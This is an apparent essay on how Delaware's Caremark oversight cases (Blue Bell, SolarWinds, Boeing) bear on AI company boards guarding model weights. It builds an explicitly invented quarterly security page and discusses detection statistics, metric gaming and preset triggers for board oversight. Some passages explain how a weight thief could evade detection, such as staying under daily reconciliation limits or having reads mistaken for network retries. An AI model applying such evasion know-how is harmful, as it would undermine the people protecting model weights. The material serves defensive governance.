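Delaware is the legal home of two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), so its courts set the standard for many American boards. Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight named after a 1996 case, *Caremark*. They can be personally liable for failing to set up a system for reporting risks, or for deliberately ignoring one they set up, but only if they acted in bad faith, which requires more than gross negligence.

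*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) gave this duty some force. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014. The board had no committee or regular schedule for food safety, and all it heard about the subject that year was that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The court held that directors must at least try to set up a reasonable reporting system. It left the design to them and didn't examine how well such a system has to work.

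The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same test to security in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software, exposing up to 18,000 customers. The judge called cybersecurity "mission critical" for such a company but dismissed the claim against its directors. In the 26 months before the company discovered the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity, and the complaint described only one briefing to a committee. The judge thought this reporting was poor but didn't consider it a complete lack of reporting. The judge also treated the effort a company puts into stopping outside criminals as a business decision, unless a law requires something specific.

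The newest ruling concerns a board that received extensive information. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing settled a shareholder suit by creating a safety committee and requiring regular reports to it. Shareholders sued again after a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet in flight in January 2024, and their complaint had 95 pages of warnings taken from the board's own reports. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case in August, citing the SolarWinds ruling, which the state's supreme court had upheld in 2023. The court endorsed the defendants' argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A warning counts against directors only if it reaches them, makes the need to act obvious and concerns the kind of misconduct that later causes the harm.

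Directors still have some reason to worry. Bloomberg Law reports that oversight suits settled for $190 million at Meta and $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora. The Blue Bell case was the first of its kind to go to trial, and the trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) describes the directors as likely to win, although their testimony about the company's reporting had surprised the court.

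Judging by the SolarWinds case, an AI company's board could probably meet the legal minimum by making a committee responsible for weight security and hearing one briefing in two years, provided no clear warning reached it. A law that required specific protections for weights would raise that minimum, since directors can't knowingly let their company break the law.

A board that wants to prevent theft needs much more than this. The courts ask whether directors acted in good faith, and directors can do so while relying on checks that fail to stop a thief. Such a board would want to hear about a suspected theft within a day, see independently tested figures, and agree beforehand on what would make it stop a project. It might also consider the harm a stolen model could do to people who own no shares in the company and to whom the directors owe no legal duty.

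### What directors know about security

Most directors of public companies think their board understands cybersecurity well enough to oversee it. In the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) of about 160 directors, 75 percent agreed that it did, and only 27 percent thought the board would benefit from recruiting an expert. Directors of private companies were less confident. NACD (2025) surveyed 86 of them, and 49 percent thought their board's understanding was good enough.

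Directors gave themselves these ratings, and someone who knows little about a subject may not notice what they are missing. Gartner (2025) asked a more practical question and found that only 10 percent of non-executive directors were strongly confident in the value of their company's security spending. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Growing CISO role poses risks for companies* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which boards have accepted that security belongs on the agenda but may not know what to do about it.

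IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) combines a survey of 17 directors with one of 663 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of security. According to Georgia CEO (2026), a news site that carried the same release, 95 percent of the security chiefs regularly update their boards, usually for about half an hour. Among the directors, 82 percent were satisfied with reports on regulation, but 53 percent wanted better reports on how new threats would affect the company.

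The 53 percent is nine of 17 directors. Even if the 17 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 30 to 75 percent. But NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) also found that directors wanted reports to look further ahead.

None of these surveys covered model weights, but they suggest that a report on weight access would have to suit directors who are comfortable with compliance, less sure about threats, and able to spend half an hour on it.

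### A quarterly page for the strongest model

The page below covers October to December 2026, the quarter that contains the 54-day run. The strongest model is run 07's latest checkpoint until training ends, and the finished model after that. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Result | Limit set in advance | Diagnosis, owner and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 4, one missing from the register until 3 December | None unregistered | Restored backup; the storage manager deleted it and is searching other backups |
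| Identities able to read the model | 41 on 31 December: 29 programs and 12 people | 45 | Within limit |
| Job starts without a valid purpose | 9 of 3,120 | 10 | Expired research entries; the head of research is reviewing them |
| Open exceptions by age | Up to 7 days: 4; 8 to 30: 6; 31 to 90: 11; over 90: 31 | None over 90 days | The head of infrastructure will close the oldest 31 by 31 January |
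| Unexplained reads | 14, of which 13 resolved and 1 open for 47 days | None open over 30 days | Shard 9311, read 41 minutes after restart 288; run 07's owner has no explanation |
| Planted tests caught | 59 of 61 | At least 55 | Analysts dismissed two single-shard reads as network retries; the head of detection is changing the procedure |
| Sampled deep audits | 300 reads traced, none faulty | At most 1 faulty | Within limit |
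| Reconciliation gaps | 38 GB on the worst day | 50 GB a day | One server stopped logging for an hour; the storage manager fixed it |

The last column follows a lesson from the Boeing case. According to *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a note on the ruling by the law firm Debevoise, Boeing's records helped the directors because they showed each risk along with its diagnosis, owner and response. The column also helps with safety, because directors can check next quarter whether the head of infrastructure closed the 31 exceptions.

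In half an hour, directors could spend just under four minutes on each row, or ten minutes on each of the three rows that broke a limit: the unregistered copy, the old exceptions and the unexplained read.

Directors would learn more by reading two of the rows together. The open case is a late read of one shard, and both planted tests that the analysts missed were also single-shard reads. Suppose 12 of the 61 tests were of that kind, so that the analysts caught 10 of the 12. With 95 percent confidence, the company could claim to catch at least 90 percent of events like those it planted overall, but it could claim only at least 56 percent for single-shard reads. The one suspicious read still open is therefore of the kind that the company is worst at catching, and others like it may never have raised an alarm.

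### Twelve questions and the answers available

Directors can answer some questions fully from the page. For others they can get only an upper bound, such as "less than 1 percent", and a few need evidence that no access log contains. The table uses the page's figures where possible and assumes an egress limit of 1 megabit per second.

| Kind of answer | Question | Evidence | Form of the answer | Decision it could prompt |
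|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who can read this model today? | Access rules, checked by a solver, with emergency access included | A list of names | Remove some of them |
| Direct | Which exceptions are overdue? | Exceptions, aged from first approval | A list with owners | Close or renew each one |
| Direct | Which rule changes widened access? | A comparison of old and new rules | A list of newly permitted accesses | Reverse a change |
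| Direct | How much data left through the known exits? | Counters at each exit | Gigabytes per day | Lower the cap |
| Direct | How long do unexplained reads stay open? | Case records | Days, including the longest case | Hire analysts or take over a case |
| Bound | What share of reads lacked a valid purpose? | 300 randomly chosen traces | Less than 1 percent | Pay for a larger sample |
| Bound | How often would the checks catch a single-shard read? | 12 planted tests | At least 56 percent of the time | Keep a stronger model out until detection improves |
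| Bound | How many reads missed the log? | Storage totals compared with the log | At least 19 on the worst day, at 2 GB each | Repair the logging or investigate |
| Bound | How soon could a thief send out a usable copy? | The cap and the size of a rounded copy | No sooner than 19 days | Lower the cap or investigate faster |
| Not from logs | Has anyone stolen the weights? | Outside intelligence; copies that turn up elsewhere | "No sign found", with a list of what staff checked | Hire outside investigators |
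| Not from logs | Was the stated purpose sincere? | Interviews; the work that the access produced | A judgment about one case | Suspend someone's access |
| Not from logs | Is the protection good enough for the next model? | Threat assessments and technical advice | A judgment about risk | Postpone training |

The direct answers take the least work to produce, and a director can act on them the same day. They cover only the systems the company knows about, so before 3 December the list of people who can read the model would have left out anyone with access to the restored backup.

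Tightening the bound from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would take one person about six years of tracing, so directors should decide what share would lead them to change anything. If they would make the same decision at 0.1 percent as at 0.9 percent, 300 traces are enough.

Investigators can check whether the work behind a stated purpose exists, although nobody can prove the purpose was sincere. A researcher who read three old checkpoints to compare them should have a comparison to show. A missing comparison proves little, since experiments fail and people abandon them, but it is a reason to ask the researcher about the access.

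### How much a clean quarter says about theft

The SolarWinds case shows why "no sign found" is a weak answer. In February 2019 managers told a board committee that the company had so far been only a "target of opportunity", and that its response process had handled 94 incidents the previous year. That count included only incidents that staff had noticed. According to the complaint, the hackers behind the later attack may have been inside the company's systems since January.

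Directors can work out roughly how far a clean report should reassure them. Let *p* be the chance of a theft in the quarter, as they saw it before reading the report, and *d* the chance that the checks would have caught one. If the checks find nothing, the chance that a theft happened anyway is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the directors start at 2 percent.

| Chance that the checks would catch a theft | Chance of a theft after a clean quarter |
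|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 56% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.8% |

A clean quarter cuts the directors' estimate by 90 percent when the checks are good but barely changes it when they are poor. Planted tests help to estimate *d* only for the methods they cover, so the last row is probably the most realistic for a capable intelligence service. The starting figure of 2 percent has to come from people who study attackers, because directors can't derive it from the access log.

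### Better numbers with the same security

Once directors set limits, managers have a reason to stay within them. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being reliable when people turn it into a target. This can happen even with honest managers, because someone with two ways to count copies will tend to find the lower count more sensible.

A cruder way to avoid reporting bad results is to stop testing. At the Blue Bell trial, a company executive testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026).

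Most rows on the quarterly page have an easy equivalent.

| Measure | How it could improve while security stays the same | What else to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Staff count a rounded or fine-tuned version as a different model | A list of every version made from these weights |
| Identities | People lose access in the last week of the quarter and get it back in January | The highest number on any day |
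| Exceptions | Engineers rewrite old exceptions as ordinary rules | Accesses that new rules permit |
| Unexplained reads | Analysts label them network retries | The network's own count of errors |
| Planted tests | Staff plant more of the easy kinds | Results for each kind |
| Reconciliation gaps | The page gives only the worst day | The total for the quarter |

The last row is the most dangerous of these because a thief could copy a finished model without ever turning the row red. A gap of 38 gigabytes a day stays within the limit, but 22 such days add up to 836 gigabytes, more than a complete copy of Llama 3 405B.

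The committee could also change some of the measures each quarter without warning. It might keep five fixed, so that directors can follow a trend, and draw three more at random from a list of 15. Internal audit would calculate those three for the whole quarter from stored records. Each measure on the list would have a 20 percent chance of being drawn in any quarter and a 59 percent chance of being drawn at least once in a year. Managers could still prepare for all 15, but improving security may be easier.

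When the measures change, directors have no earlier figures to compare a new one with, so they may not know whether 70 identities is a lot. The company can reduce this problem by calculating the same figure for earlier quarters, if it kept the records.

### The four reads that appear in no row

Suppose the late read of shard 9311 is one of the five bad reads in the running example. The other four each came a few seconds after a legitimate read of the same shard, so the software counted them as network retries. They look just like the nearly 2,800 real retries the run produced at the usual rate of about six per restart.

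The page therefore shows only one of the five bad reads. If the run's owner says the late read came from a debugging tool, and the head of security accepts this without checking, that row returns to within its limit. The company closes its old exceptions and deletes the stray copy. In the next report all eight rows are within their limits, even though nobody has found any of the five bad reads.

Boeing's board had much better oversight than a single page could provide. Its safety committee met at least 23 times in about two and a half years, and the company hid objects in aircraft to test whether inspectors would find them. But the door plug came off because workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. The workers made no record of the removal, according to Yim, Cohen and Weiden in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. The directors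 therefore could not have learned about the bolts from any summary of the company's records, however honest.

People below the board may know what the records omit. At SolarWinds, a security strategist warned managers about weaknesses in 2017 and resigned after they failed to make the changes he wanted. In 2019 an outsider told the technology staff that the company was using the password "solarwinds123". The complaint didn't allege that any director heard about either warning. The first came before the company was listed, but both show how easily a warning can fail to reach the board.

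A minority report would let such people get their concerns to the directors. Any analyst, auditor or engineer who thinks the page is misleading could attach a short dissent, which managers could reply to but not edit. On the page for run 07, an analyst might write that "network retry" had become the default explanation for anything small.

Directors may need this more than they realise, because the executives they meet most often are the ones most likely to tell them that things are going well. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of 520 executives, 95 percent of those who sat on the board themselves rated it excellent or good, compared with 17 percent of those who rarely dealt with it.

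Lawyers might advise against minority reports, because a written warning is evidence that directors knew. Yim and colleagues describe a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank in which the judge treated a disgruntled former executive's complaint as a red flag, and accepted that several weaker warnings could add up to one. But the Boeing ruling found that thorough reporting of risks doesn't by itself make directors disloyal. Under either ruling, directors who read a minority report and record a sensible response are in a much better position than directors who ignore it.

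Fear of objecting is harder to deal with. Boeing had a confidential programme for raising safety concerns, and shareholders still alleged that the company had retaliated against whistleblowers. A quarter with no dissents may mean that everyone agrees with the page, or that nobody dares to object. Directors could get a better idea of which is true by choosing two analysts at random and talking to them without their managers present.

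### Decisions made before the bad news

Directors may understand a problem and still do nothing. In the Regions Bank case, according to Yim and colleagues, the board took a year and a half to end a practice it knew was illegal, apparently to give the company time to plan for the lost revenue. An AI company's board might be tempted to leave a known weakness open until after a product launch. The security chief may not be able to make the board act either. SecurityBrief's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026) reports that only 10 percent of security chiefs influenced financial decisions.

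Preset triggers would take some of these decisions out of the moment. The board and managers agree in calm conditions that a certain result has a certain consequence. For example:

- If more than 200 gigabytes goes missing from the log in a week, the key service stops releasing keys to research jobs.
- If anyone finds an unregistered full copy, outside investigators start work within seven days.
- If the company catches fewer than 80 percent of any kind of planted test, it keeps stronger models out of that environment until it passes a new round.

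Whether the third trigger fires depends on its wording. In the invented quarter, analysts caught 10 of 12 single-shard tests, or 83 percent, so the trigger wouldn't fire as written. It would fire if it required the company to show with 95 percent confidence that analysts catch at least 80 percent of such tests, because with two misses in 12 tests the company could show only that they catch at least 56 percent.

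Triggers also let directors hear about serious events sooner. Directors would not learn of the 14 November late read until January, but a thief could send out a rounded copy in 19 days. Boeing's system was meant to notify the board or its safety committee of serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. An AI company could do the same for a few events, such as a large reconciliation gap or an unapproved change to the egress limit.

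Some alarms will be false. Stopping run 07 for six hours would idle 16,384 GPUs, which would cost about $200,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. That is a small loss compared with losing the model. But after faulty logs cause three false alarms in a month, managers will ask for a higher limit, and they may be right to. The committee should vote on any such change, and the next page should show the old limit beside the new one.

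A trigger works only if somebody has the authority to act on it. The independent committee that the White House accord calls for could have the power to order a pause, or only to recommend one. Even a committee that can order a pause may not do so if a founder controls enough votes to replace the directors. Publishing the triggers would help a little, since a company that ignored one would be breaking a public promise.

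### An adviser who works for the committee

Someone also has to notice that 38 gigabytes a day is too much. Boeing agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. An AI company could similarly recruit directors who understand clusters and access rules, but few people understand both, and many of them already work for an AI company.

A technical adviser would be easier to find. The committee would choose and pay the adviser, who would have no vote and wouldn't report to the head of security. Before each meeting, the adviser could pick one row of the page and rebuild it from the original records. For the identities row, the adviser would rerun the access rules for several dates in the quarter. If the count was 70 on 12 November and 41 on 31 December, the directors could ask at the meeting why it fell.

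The adviser could also help directors interpret test results. A director would probably be pleased to read that analysts caught 59 of 61 planted tests, but someone who has run such tests would ask which two they missed.

The other directors may stop thinking about the subject and just ask the adviser whether everything is fine. To guard against this, the committee can have a different director explain one row at each meeting, with the adviser there to correct mistakes.

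The adviser may also hope for a job or a contract at the company. A ban on other work there for two years afterwards would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off some of the best candidates.
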